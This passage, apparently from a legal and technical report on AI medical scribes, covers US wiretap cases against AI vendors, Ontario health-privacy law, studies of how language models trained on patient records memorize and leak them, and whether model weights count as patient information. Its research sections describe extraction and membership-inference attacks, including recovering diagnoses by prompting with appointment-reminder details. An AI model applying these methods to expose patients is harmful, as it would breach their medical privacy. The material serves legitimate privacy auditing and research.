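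*Lisota v. Heartland Dental* concerned RingCentral's phone system, which transcribed and analysed patients' calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas report that a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the claim in January 2026, though the plaintiff could try again. The federal Wiretap Act exempts interceptions that a communications provider makes in the ordinary course of its business, and the judge found that transcription and analysis were essential to the service RingCentral sold. The judge distinguished cases in which a company used intercepted conversations for targeted advertising. Ontario similarly limits an electronic service provider to what is necessary for its services. An exam-room scribe may not qualify for the American exemption, because it records a conversation in a room rather than carrying a phone call.

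Patients may also have trouble finding out what a vendor holds. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* apparently describes the same dispute, in which a patient, Gail Renee Raphael, tried to get the recording of a telehealth visit. In Ontario, a recording that identifies a patient and concerns her care is personal health information whether or not it is part of the chart, and the limits on agents apply to it.

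### Ambriz v. Google and the capability test

Section 631 of California's Penal Code punishes outsiders who listen in on a call without everyone's consent, but it exempts the parties to the call. When a business has another company transcribe its calls, judges must decide whether that company is an outsider or in effect part of the business. This is close to the question of whether a vendor is a clinic's agent. The usual comparison is to two older cases. In one, a man who taped his own phone conversation broke no law because the other person knew he was listening. In the other, a woman had someone secretly listen to her call with her ex-husband, and the court held that the ex-husband had a valid claim against the listener.

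*Ambriz v. Google* concerns software that transcribes customer-service calls and suggests replies to staff. Google called its product the modern equivalent of a tape recorder, according to *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025), a law journal article. Google won an initial ruling in June 2024 because California exempts telephone companies and their agents, and Judge Rita Lin found that Google was acting as Verizon's agent when it helped with Verizon's calls (*Google's Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*). The plaintiffs' amended complaint included calls to a home improvement chain, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

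In February 2025 the same judge let the case proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) describes the two tests she had to choose between. The extension test treats a vendor as an outsider only if it used the data for its own purposes, while the capability test requires only that it could do so. Judge Lin adopted the capability test because section 631 has a separate clause that punishes people for using what they overheard, and the extension test would apply that clause's use requirement to the whole section.

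Google's own terms were enough to show capability at that stage because they allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business customer gave permission. The plaintiffs did not have to show that any customer had. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports that in August 2026, plaintiffs suing over the same product were opposing another motion to dismiss, arguing that Google can't rely on its business customers' privacy policies to show that callers consented.

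Other judges have followed the capability test. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) concerns ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes phone orders for Domino's. The company's website said that millions of conversations made its system evolve faster, and its privacy policy mentioned improving its products. The court treated ConverseNow as an outsider. The order also discusses a case that shows the test's limits, about a chat service that Salesforce ran for Kaiser, a health care organization. The judge in that case applied the capability test but at first dismissed the claim, because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Salesforce could do anything with the chats except give them to Kaiser. The claim survived after they added details of how Salesforce trained AI models on such conversations.

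Capability seems to matter less once a case gets past the complaint. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a judgment for Converse in July 2025. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the plaintiff's evidence showed, at most, that a chat vendor could read her messages, not that it had read them in transit. Reading messages in transit is a separate element of the offence from the vendor's status as an outsider, so the ruling doesn't overturn the capability test. But a plaintiff whose complaint survives because of a vendor's terms of service may later need evidence of what the vendor did. According to *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, another Ninth Circuit case, *Popa v. Microsoft*, pushes in the same direction. The judges there rejected a claim over software that recorded a website visit because the plaintiff had suffered no concrete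 harm.

### Which test fits Ontario's wording

Ontario's definition of an agent favours a test of what a vendor does over what it could do, because the definition depends on whose purposes the vendor is acting for. The limits on an electronic service provider also restrict what it does with the information. Neither rule excludes a company just because it is able to misuse the records. If that were enough, a clinic could hardly have any agents, since even a bookkeeper with access to the ledger could copy the addresses in it. Judge Lin's reason for preferring a capability test depended on a separate clause about use in California's statute, so it doesn't apply in Ontario.

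The harder cases are those where a vendor has reserved a right to train on the records but hasn't yet exercised it. If the vendor keeps transcripts longer than the service needs so that it can train on them later, it is already storing them for its own purposes, even before any training happens. By contrast, a vendor that may train only if the clinic agrees, and whose clinic has said no, has no such purpose. Under the capability test as Judge Lin applied it, both vendors could be outsiders.

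| Arrangement | Capability test | Extension test | Ontario's definition of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's contract and settings rule out reuse | Probably part of the customer | Part of the customer | Agent |
| The vendor may train only with the clinic's permission, which it doesn't have | Outsider, on the reasoning in *Ambriz* | Part of the customer | Agent |
| The vendor stores transcripts for possible training but hasn't trained | Outsider | Arguably part of the customer until it uses them | Probably not an agent for the extra storage |
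| The vendor trains its own product | Outsider | Outsider | Probably not an agent for the training |

What a vendor could do with records still matters elsewhere in PHIPA. Making records available is enough to disclose them, so if a vendor is neither an agent nor a compliant electronic service provider, the clinic has disclosed the records even if nobody at the vendor opens the file. A custodian's duty to protect records also requires it to consider what a supplier could do with them. The hospital in the Otter.ai breach reasoned this way when it rewrote its policy to tell staff that entering patient information in an unapproved tool is a breach because vendors may train on it.

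A clinic can check a vendor's terms and settings more easily than the vendor's conduct, so it is sensible to choose a vendor that is unable to reuse the records, even though the legal definition doesn't require it.

### What case reports leave out

Arrangements that work properly don't produce cases, and neither does misuse that nobody notices. Suppose that clinics have *N* arrangements with AI vendors, that a share *m* of them involve misuse, and that someone detects a share *d* of the misuse. The number of cases is then

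cases = *N* × *m* × *d*

Ten cases from 10,000 arrangements could mean that 0.1% of vendors misuse records and all of them get caught, or equally that 20% do and only one in 200 gets caught. The case reports can't be used to distinguish these possibilities because they give only the product of the misuse rate *m* and the detection rate *d*.

Patients and hospitals probably have particular trouble detecting when a vendor trains on their records. The Ontario hospital learned about Otter.ai because the tool emailed its summary to 65 people, and Saucedo learned about Abridge from a sentence in his notes. Neither would have seen any such sign if a vendor had added their transcripts to a training set. Lawyers rely on what companies publish, and Farley and Saladrigas note that they search vendors' marketing for language about model training. A vendor that doesn't advertise its training is therefore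 less likely to be sued for it.

Most of the American rulings also came before anyone had tested the evidence. On a motion to dismiss, the judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ConverseNow ruling doesn't establish that the company trained on customers' pizza orders. Likewise, a dismissal for lack of standing, as in Dinerstein's case, doesn't establish that the defendant behaved well.

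The number of cases in a place depends heavily on its rules about damages. Under California's wiretap law, plaintiffs can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. In Ontario, a patient can generally sue under PHIPA only after the commissioner has made a final order or a court has convicted someone of an offence, and then only for actual harm, with damages for mental anguish capped at $10,000. Ontario's commissioner also resolves many reported breaches without a formal decision, as with the Otter.ai letter, which doesn't name the hospital. The scarcity of Ontario cases about AI vendors is therefore weak evidence that vendors there are keeping to the agent's role.

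## Experiments on memorization in models trained on patient records

A vendor that trains a model on patient records without disclosing it leaves few outward signs, but the model itself may contain evidence. Researchers have tested whether someone who can only send text to a model and read its replies can recover patients' details. Their results apply to vendors that fine-tune models, for one clinic or for many, and to vendors that train on poorly de-identified records, but not to vendors that only process records or keep logs.

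### What counts as memorization

The usual definition of memorization, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues wrote for language models in general, covers text that a person can extract by prompting. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) applies it to health records. A passage *s* that directly follows a passage *p* in the training data is extractable if the model, given *p*, writes exactly *s* when it chooses the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. The length of *p* matters a lot, because an attacker who has to supply 500 tokens of a patient's note to get the next 30 already has most of what they could want.

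This definition does not involve any comparison with text outside the training data. That rarely causes problems for web pages, because a long passage of someone else's prose is very hard to guess, but medical records are much easier to guess.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 patients' records and leaves out the records of 1,000 similar patients (the "held-out" patients). A researcher gives the model the first half of each record from both groups and counts how often it correctly fills in two details from the second half: a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, in records whose first half mentions metformin and high blood sugar, and a random four-digit file number.

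| Detail | Correct for training patients | Correct for held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 700 of 1,000 | 690 of 1,000 |
| File number | 30 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

The diabetes result looks alarming until one reads the last column. The model has learned that metformin goes with diabetes, as any medical student does, and it completes strangers' records almost as well. What counts is the excess:

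excess = rate for training patients − rate for held-out patients

The gap for diabetes is 1 percentage point, and chance alone often produces a gap of one or two points in groups this size. The model gives the correct file number for only 30 training patients (3%), but a guess would be right about once in 10,000 tries, so the model must have memorized nearly all of those 30 numbers.

Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself is a poor substitute for testing it on held-out patients. Before training, it might have filled in diabetes for only 400 patients, because it had never seen records in this hospital's format. The rise from 400 to 700 would mostly come from learning medicine and the hospital's style of record, rather than from memorizing these patients.

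The file number works here because nothing else in the record predicts it. Real records contain few details like that, so researchers plant their own, called canaries. In Stibbe and colleagues' version, each patient's record ends with a label, A or B, that the researchers assign at random. After training they give the model the rest of the record and look at the probability it assigns to the correct label:

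score = 2 × (probability of the correct label) − 1

A score of 0 means no preference between labels, 1 means complete confidence in the right label, and −1 means complete confidence in the wrong one. Held-out patients also get random labels, and their scores should average about zero. If training patients score higher, the model has retained something about them. That doesn't prove that a diagnosis could also be extracted, since the random labels are not clinical events.

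In another kind of test, membership inference, researchers try to tell whether a given record was in the training data, usually from how confidently the model handles it. They report the result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a company trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person was in the training data also learns that the person has had cancer.

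### Early extraction work

In 2021 Carlini's team got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce passages of its training data word for word, including people's contact details. Another team did the same with a commercial chatbot in 2023. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts both results and adds that fine-tuned models have leaked personal information at even higher rates.

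In an early experiment in 2021, Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on hospital notes and tried to recover patients' names and conditions. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lehman's simple probes extracted nothing meaningful. BERT is small and doesn't generate long passages, so the result is weak reassurance about the models vendors use now.

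### Names that appear only in the inputs

When a vendor fine-tunes a scribe on transcripts and signed notes, the transcripts contain things people said that the notes leave out, such as the husband's remark about losing his job. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. Using 26,306 discharge letters from the orthopaedics department of a Munich university hospital, they fine-tuned models to write each letter's follow-up plan. They masked names in the plans, so identifiers appeared only in the models' input.

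The researchers tested a model by giving it the 50 tokens that came before a person's name in a letter from its training data and checking whether it completed the name. In an easier version, they also gave it the name's first letter. Most of their tests used Llama 3.2 1B, a small downloadable model from Meta.

In the harder test, the model completed one name both before and after fine-tuning. With the first letter supplied, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but they covered 15 distinct names both times. When the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points, the fine-tuned models averaged about 46 correct completions and 14 distinct names over five runs. Fine-tuning apparently made the model produce the same few names more often without adding new ones.

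For some identifiers, the number of correct completions fell after fine-tuning. In the harder test, the model correctly completed 775 postal codes before fine-tuning and 30 afterwards. It had not been trained on these private letters before fine-tuning, so the 775 must have been good guesses about where a Munich hospital's correspondents live. Across all types of identifier, correct completions fell from 2,148 to 1,378.

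The study has no held-out patients and compares the fine-tuned model only with the same model before fine-tuning, which makes its numbers hard to interpret. For example, one looser count accepted any name that occurred anywhere in the letters, not just the right one. Under that count, rewording the prompt raised the fine-tuned model's total from 1,334 distinct names to 17,725, and the researchers conclude that the plain test understates memorization. But the untuned model's count rose almost as much, from 719 to 17,282, so most of those names were common German ones that any model would produce.

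Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, report much more copying. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter Llama models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from a Yale-affiliated health system with the identifiers left in. They then gave each model the opening of a training record and looked for 30 consecutive tokens, roughly twenty words, that matched the original. With a 50-token opening, fine-tuning raised the general-purpose model's match rate from zero to 2.3%.

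That model also reproduced 3,192 identifiers across its 10,000 outputs. The researchers confirmed that each one occurred in the patient's record, but the model may have guessed some of them. Of these identifiers, 2,212 were dates or ages, and a model given the start of an elderly patient's note will sometimes guess the right age. Another 901 were names. The researchers' example is a doctor's signature on a report, so an unknown share of the names may belong to staff.

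They also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the source text and found 98 sensitive details that no standard list of identifiers covers, including 19 references to drinking, smoking or drug use. Their automatic detector had missed 30 identifiers in the same sample, but 23 of them were the patient's gender.

The Yale study, too, uses the untuned model as its baseline rather than held-out patients. Still, the general-purpose model produced no 30-token matches before fine-tuning when given only 50 tokens. Long matches are also harder to guess than an age or a postal code, so some of the copying is surely real.

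### What an appointment reminder can reveal

Ronaghi and colleagues ran the test that is most informative for a family clinic. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a downloadable model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small American family practices. The notes contained names and dates, and the model was trained on each note three times. They included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to estimate an upper bound on the harm.

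They then prompted the model with what different people might know about a patient. A casual acquaintance knows things like age, sex, marital status and occupation. A caregiver may also know some of the patient's medications. Someone who has seen an appointment reminder knows the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and clinic. In each case the model wrote a clinical note about the patient, and another model checked whether the note disclosed any of six conditions: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV.

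The control group makes the results convincing. For each condition, the researchers assembled 400 patients, half of whom were in the training data. Within each half, 100 had the condition and 100 didn't. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. If the model were only inferring depression from someone's age and sex, it would do equally well for both halves.

| What the person prompting the model has | Average AUC, training patients | Advantage over patients outside the training data |
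|---|---|---|
| Public details such as age and occupation | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus the patient's name | 0.568 | +0.020 |
| The same, plus some medications | 0.593 | +0.024 |
| Appointment details | 0.739 | +0.223 |

The AUC jumped with the appointment details, which contain no medical information, reaching 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. About 96% of the notes the model wrote from appointment details contained at least one passage copied from the patient's own record, and those notes drew on an average of nearly three of the patient's past visits. In the example clinic, the husband of the woman with the cough could get all five details from a reminder on the fridge.

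The researchers also measured how much of the copied text came from templates. Doctors fill in much of a note from templates, such as a list of symptoms the patient doesn't have, and copying a template reveals nothing. Templates made up 36% of the copied tokens overall and about 87.5% in the part of the note that reviews symptoms by body system. Some 45% of the copied passages occurred in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% in the notes of over 8,000 patients. A test that counts every copied passage as a leak therefore exaggerates the danger, which is a reason for caution about the 2.3% from Yale.

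The results for diagnoses also need careful interpretation. The researchers calculated each AUC only from notes that mentioned the condition, which for HIV and abortion was about a third of the notes on average. When the model attributed HIV to someone from appointment details, it was right every time, but nearly half the patients in that test had HIV, compared with fewer than 1% in the training data. Someone who tried ordinary patients one by one would probably see more false positives.

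These are also close to the worst conditions a vendor could create, since the model was trained on whole notes with identifiers left in. The researchers tested it before the further training that turns a text-completing model into a product that follows instructions. They note that such training might suppress the copying or make the model more willing to answer questions that seek private information.

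### Models trained on coded records

Some health models are trained on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and the time between them, with no free text. Researchers can study these models openly because they have access to MIMIC-IV, a large set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, devised six tests and ran them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV. They gave it part of a patient's record, with any code for the sensitive condition removed, and checked whether it predicted substance abuse, a mental health condition or an infectious disease such as HIV. With demographic details alone, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62, and the model never predicted a sensitive condition often enough to pass the researchers' threshold. With the first 50 codes of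 the record, the AUC rose to between 0.72 and 0.75.

A rise like that can come from memorization or just from better medical reasoning. In one case, the model predicted HIV, which a good doctor might also suspect, for a patient whose record showed a very low count of a type of immune cell. In another, the record showed little more than that a 48-year-old had fallen and gone to the emergency department, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. The researchers flagged this prediction because nothing in the prompt obviously supported it.

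To test whether a prediction came from a general pattern or from one memorized patient, the researchers changed a detail such as the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If the prediction disappears when the age changes by a year or two, the model has probably memorized that patient. In the examples they describe, predictions changed gradually with age, which points to a general pattern. They also compared 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data and found no significant difference in the model's confidence.

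*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Llemr, a question-answering model that combines coded MIMIC-IV records with ordinary language. The attack tried to distinguish 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in the model's training data from 10,000 held-out pairs, and reached an AUC of 0.539. When the questions were reworded, as an attacker without the exact text would have to do, the AUC was 0.540. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out pairs, the attack caught 1.5% of training pairs, barely better than guessing.

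The most careful audit of this kind is Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a fairly small model, with 49.5 million parameters, on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and ran three tests:

- They gave the model up to 400 tokens of a record and asked for the next 100. It did better with more context, but it did so for 3,000 held-out patients almost as well as for 3,000 training patients. The largest gap was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.
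- They took 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with depression and gave the model just enough of each record to single that patient out. At its best point in training, the model produced the depression code in 16.4% of attempts for training patients and 16.8% for held-out ones.
- They trained a matching model with random A or B labels at the end of each record. The AUC for recovering training patients' labels climbed from 0.512 early in training to 0.549. For held-out patients it stayed at chance.

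The test using the labels found a weak trace of memorization that the other tests couldn't distinguish from ordinary prediction. About 30,500 training patients scored above 0.1 and about 22,300 scored below −0.1, when the two counts should have been nearly equal. The trace was spread thinly, with only one patient in the training set scoring above 0.5 and one below −0.5.

A null result is informative only if the test could have found the effect. The team therefore trained a second model on just 1,000 patients until it had clearly memorized their records, and the label test then recovered the labels almost perfectly. The depression test is less conclusive because its prompts were deliberately short, and about a third of the patients had their first depression code more than 1,000 tokens into the record, so the model might never have reached it.

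### Synthetic records

A scribe vendor might follow the privacy regulators' advice and train on synthetic data. But if the synthetic visits come from a model trained on real records, that model can memorize those records too.

Stibbe and colleagues compared the privacy tests that the developers of four such generators had published. All four reported a membership test, but the tests differed greatly. HALO's developers labelled the half of the records closest to its output as training records, while CEHR-GPT's developers discarded the order of events before measuring how similar two patients' records were. One generator's developers reported an accuracy and another's an AUC. A clinic therefore can't compare the results, and it learns very little from a vendor's statement that its synthetic data "passed a membership inference test".

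As a demonstration, they deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients. It recovered those patients' random labels with an average score of 0.97, and its reconstructions of their records came close to perfect as the prompts got longer. For held-out patients, the average score was almost exactly zero. The experiment shows that the method detects heavy memorization and that such memorization comes with real reconstruction of records. It does not estimate risk. The team's larger audit begins to address how much a normally trained generator leaks.

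### Patients hidden by the average

Most of these results are averages over thousands of people, which can hide a small group at high risk. If ten patients out of 10,000 have an AUC of 0.99 and everyone else has 0.5, the mean is 0.5005.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, looked for such patients in seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart tracings and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the other 100. For a single record, let *m*₁ and *s*₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the confidence of the models that trained on it, and *m*₀ and *s*₀ the same for the models that didn't. Then

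AUC for the record = Φ( (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₀²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means are equal, the result is 0.5. If they are three standard deviations apart, and both groups vary equally, it is about 0.98.

The attack did little better than chance overall, but in every dataset a few patients had scores close to 1. Patients from small groups were more likely to be among them. In the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, made up more than twice as large a share of the most exposed 1% of records as of the whole dataset.

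These models classify images and measurements and don't write text, and the attacker must already have at least part of the patient's record. Still, the result is a reason not to read an AUC of 0.54 as "safe for everyone". The label scores in Stibbe and colleagues' audit of 228,508 patients are somewhat reassuring on this point, since hardly anyone scored highly. But a random label is equally arbitrary for every patient, while the patients in the Munich-led study seem to stand out because their medical data is unusual.

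### Which conditions raise leakage

In the studies of text, the attacker's prior knowledge made the biggest difference. In the family-practice study, knowing appointment details made the critical difference. At Yale, the rate of copied passages rose from 2.3% when the prompt contained 50 tokens of a record to 28% when it contained 500, although the untuned model's rate also rose, to 7%. With coded records, longer prompts helped the model about as much for patients outside the training data as for those in it, so most of that improvement came from prediction rather than memorization.

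More passes over the training data also increase memorization. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tracked it during fine-tuning on student essays, invented job applications and real clinical cases. Developers normally stop training when the model stops improving on data it hasn't seen. Memorization kept rising until training had run about ten times longer than that, then levelled off. Stopping at the usual point prevented much of it but not all. Li and colleagues found that copying increased substantially by the third or fourth pass, although the model kept getting better at diagnosis until the seventh. They also found a published medical model that copied 18% of passages from its training questions, against 3% when they repeated the training, and suspect that the original developers trained it for too long.

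Models memorize more when the training set is small and when it contains details they can't work out from anything else. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues demonstrated the effect of such details with invented job applicants, each of whom had a number that followed from other facts by a hidden rule. The model learned the rule and memorized almost nothing when the rule was easy, but memorized each applicant's number when the rule was too hard. In a similar medical experiment, they attached a made-up patient code to each clinical case and later asked the model for the diagnosis from the code alone.

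For an AI scribe, this suggests that drafting is fairly low-risk, because most of a note follows from the transcript the model is given. The risk should be concentrated in details the doctor adds from elsewhere, such as a test result or a specialist's name. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The evidence on model size conflicts. Knolle and colleagues found that in a set of skin photographs, no images had near-perfect scores with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with a much larger one. At Yale, a 70-billion-parameter medical model reproduced about twice as much of its clinical guidelines as a 7-billion-parameter version. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when training stopped at the normal point. In the Munich discharge letters, larger models completed more names before they had seen any of the letters, and fine-tuning the 8- and 12-billion-parameter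 models lowered the count. Larger models have already learned more names, towns and medical text before fine-tuning, so a test without held-out patients can overstate how much they have memorized.

The evidence on whether repetition increases memorization is mixed. Work on general language models has found that duplicated text is easier to extract, and Ronaghi and colleagues suspect the same of clinical notes, where doctors often paste an old note into a new one. Over a third of the revealing passages that were specific to one patient occurred in several of that patient's notes. But Szep and colleagues found that how often a name occurred in the letters explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. The model produced names in letterheads, which were among the most frequent, only when they trained it with a learning rate ten times higher. The results may differ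 because the first study counted repeated passages and the second counted repeated names. A paragraph that recurs in the same context trains the model to make the same predictions each time, while a surgeon's name scattered across thousands of unrelated letters doesn't help with the task.

Identifiers are the most likely explanation for the wide gap that remains between the family-practice study and the MIMIC-IV studies. A name, a date of birth and a visit date together occur in only one patient's notes, so a prompt containing them can lead a model to reproduce that patient's text. The MIMIC-IV models never received names or real dates. De-identifying the family-practice notes would probably have removed much of the leakage, but the researchers didn't test this, and they note that de-identification is imperfect. Differences in model size, type of text and amount of data could also explain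 part of the gap.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments involves a large commercial model trained on customers' patient data. The largest model fine-tuned on identifiable patient records had 12 billion parameters, and researchers could either download the weights of each model or train it themselves. Li and colleagues leave tests of models available only through commercial interfaces to future work. No published experiment has measured memorization in a model that a vendor fine-tunes on OpenAI's or Microsoft's servers with pooled transcripts from several hundred clinics.

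None of these studies tested an AI scribe or recorded voices. A scribe takes in speech and returns a note, which limits how a curious person with a clinic login can probe the model, though an engineer at the vendor could send text straight to it. No study traced a leak to an actual patient, so the harm in each case is inferred from what the model wrote.

The studies that found little show that particular attacks failed, not that a model is safe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to extract as much as possible, even though their study found a good deal. The alarming figures from family practice come from one model and one set of notes, and Ronaghi and colleagues present them as evidence that serious leakage can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

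Outsiders can't easily fill the gap, because a proper test needs a list of who was in the training data, which the vendor has. The vendor could keep some patients' records out of training, plant random labels in the rest and report the difference between the two groups. In Stibbe and colleagues' audit, the labels barely reduced the model's performance. The model with labels had an average AUC of 0.815 on five hospital prediction tasks, against 0.817 for the model without them.

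A clinic could run a crude memorization test by recording a made-up visit, with an invented patient and a few random details, and checking months later whether the scribe ever produces those details. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the visit, but the clinic would learn almost nothing if it didn't, because a model trained on hundreds of thousands of records may retain very little of any one of them.

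## Whether a trained model counts as patient information in law

Suppose the scribe vendor fine-tunes a model on the family clinic's transcripts. When the contract ends, the vendor deletes every recording, transcript and note, sends the clinic a certificate of deletion, and keeps the model. Whether the vendor still holds patient information depends on how the law treats the model's weights. Ontario's commissioner does not seem to have ruled on this, so the answer must come mainly from the wording of PHIPA. The reasoning of European regulators and copyright judges on similar questions helps a little.

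### Information and records

PHIPA distinguishes personal health information from records of it and regulates both. The Government of Ontario's text defines personal health information as identifying information about an individual "in oral or recorded form" that relates to matters such as the person's health or care. Information counts as identifying if it is reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances that someone could use it, alone or with other information, to identify the person. A record can take any form or medium, but the term excludes "a computer program or other mechanism that can produce a record".

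Some duties in the Act apply to personal health information and others to records of it. Section 17 restricts an agent's power to retain the information, whatever form it takes. Section 13, on secure disposal, applies to records, and so does a patient's right of access. Section 12 requires a custodian to protect the information against theft, loss and unauthorized use or disclosure, and the records against unauthorized copying, modification or disposal. A model's weights could therefore be subject to some of these duties but not others.

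### The argument that weights are outside the Act

The exclusion from the definition of "record" helps the vendor most. It covers a mechanism that can produce a record, and a model that writes clinical notes fits that wording almost exactly. The vendor can add that if the weights aren't a record, any information they contain isn't in "recorded form". On this argument, the Act wouldn't cover that information, because it isn't in oral form either.

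The vendor can also argue that the weights contain no information about any individual, because each patient's transcript only slightly changed billions of shared numbers. Even if the model retained some information about a patient, the vendor would say that identification isn't reasonably foreseeable, because extracting that information takes skill and a clinic's staff can't send the model arbitrary prompts. Experiments on models trained on coded records found very little memorization, which supports this last point.

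### The argument that leaking weights are inside it

The exclusion may not cover weights. Weights are a file of numbers that a program reads, much as database software reads a table of patients, and that table is still a record even though it is useless without the software. Legislators presumably added the exclusion so that custodians would not have to hand over their software to a patient who asks for a chart. But the vendor's reading is closer to the literal words, and a court could adopt either reading.

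A stronger argument doesn't depend on the meaning of "record". Personal health information includes oral information that nobody writes down, so legislators evidently did not limit the definition to the contents of records. "Recorded form" can then have its ordinary meaning of information fixed in some medium. If a model's output can reveal that a particular patient had an abortion, and only because training fixed that fact in the model's weights, the weights contain information about her in recorded form.

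That leaves the question of identification. In the family-practice study, a model wrote revealing notes when the researchers gave it the details on an appointment reminder. Those details fit the definition's phrase "with other information". *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, makes a similar point about European law. It treats the prompt as the means of identification and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt. Under that test, the same weights might be personal data on an engineer's computer but not in a scribe with a narrow interface.

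If weights contain information but aren't a record, the husband who mentioned losing his job has less protection than his wife. Under section 4(3), his remark counted as personal health information only because the transcript was a record that also contained her health information. A model that repeated his remark might contain her health information but none of his.

### Secure destruction

The strongest provision for the clinic may be the definition in section 1(5.1) of Ontario Regulation 329/04, under which destroying a record counts as secure disposal only if its reconstruction is not reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances. Coarsely shredded paper and a carelessly wiped hard drive clearly fail this test.

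This rule applies to the deleted transcripts, which were certainly records. Whatever makes reconstruction possible doesn't have to be a record itself, so a vendor that deletes the transcripts but keeps a model that can rewrite substantial parts of them hasn't destroyed them securely. Calling the model a "mechanism that can produce a record" doesn't help the vendor, since the regulation is meant to prevent the record from being produced again.

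The regulation doesn't specify how much of a record someone must be able to recover for it to count as reconstructed. A model that repeats twenty words of a twelve-minute conversation has hardly reconstructed it, but one that can output the patient's diagnosis, medications and visit date arguably has. The custodian has the duty to dispose of records securely, so the clinic could be in breach because of a model it has never seen, and would have to rely on its contract to recover any losses from the vendor.

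Extraction methods improve, so a deletion that is secure now may look less secure in a few years. A court would presumably judge the deletion by what was foreseeable at the time. Section 17 is stricter because retaining information is a continuing act. If a new technique makes it foreseeable that someone could extract patients' details from an old model, a vendor that still has the model may be retaining personal health information from then on.

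### Hamburg against the European Data Protection Board

The GDPR protects "personal data", meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It has no exclusion for mechanisms that produce records, so the European debate is about whether a model's weights contain personal data and how easily someone could extract it.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a language model stores no personal data, so keeping one on a server does not count as processing such data. In the paper's example, software splits the name Mia Müller into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. The paper contrasts these fragments with a library card number, which exists to point to one person. It also rejects a comparison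 with encryption, because a key restores an encrypted text in full and nothing restores a model's whole training set.

The last point is true, but a single recovered diagnosis can still harm a patient. The paper concedes that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, but argues that this is unlikely to matter legally, because attacks take expertise and time, checking the results requires the original data, and the attack itself may be illegal. A scribe vendor has the expertise, and has the original data until it deletes the files.

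The point about illegality would also fail in Ontario. The test under PHIPA is whether it is foreseeable that someone *could* use the information to identify a person, with no exception for unlawful methods. Section 11.2 already bans re-identification, so if a ban made identification unforeseeable, even badly cleaned datasets would count as de-identified.

The European Data Protection Board took a different view that December, in response to questions from the Irish regulator. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. National regulators should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For that, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

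- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

The EDPB says regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the possibility that the model itself leaks. An internal model that only employees can reach may need less testing than a public one. Output filters may help against people who query the model, but they may do nothing against someone who has the weights. The EDPB also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to show compliance.

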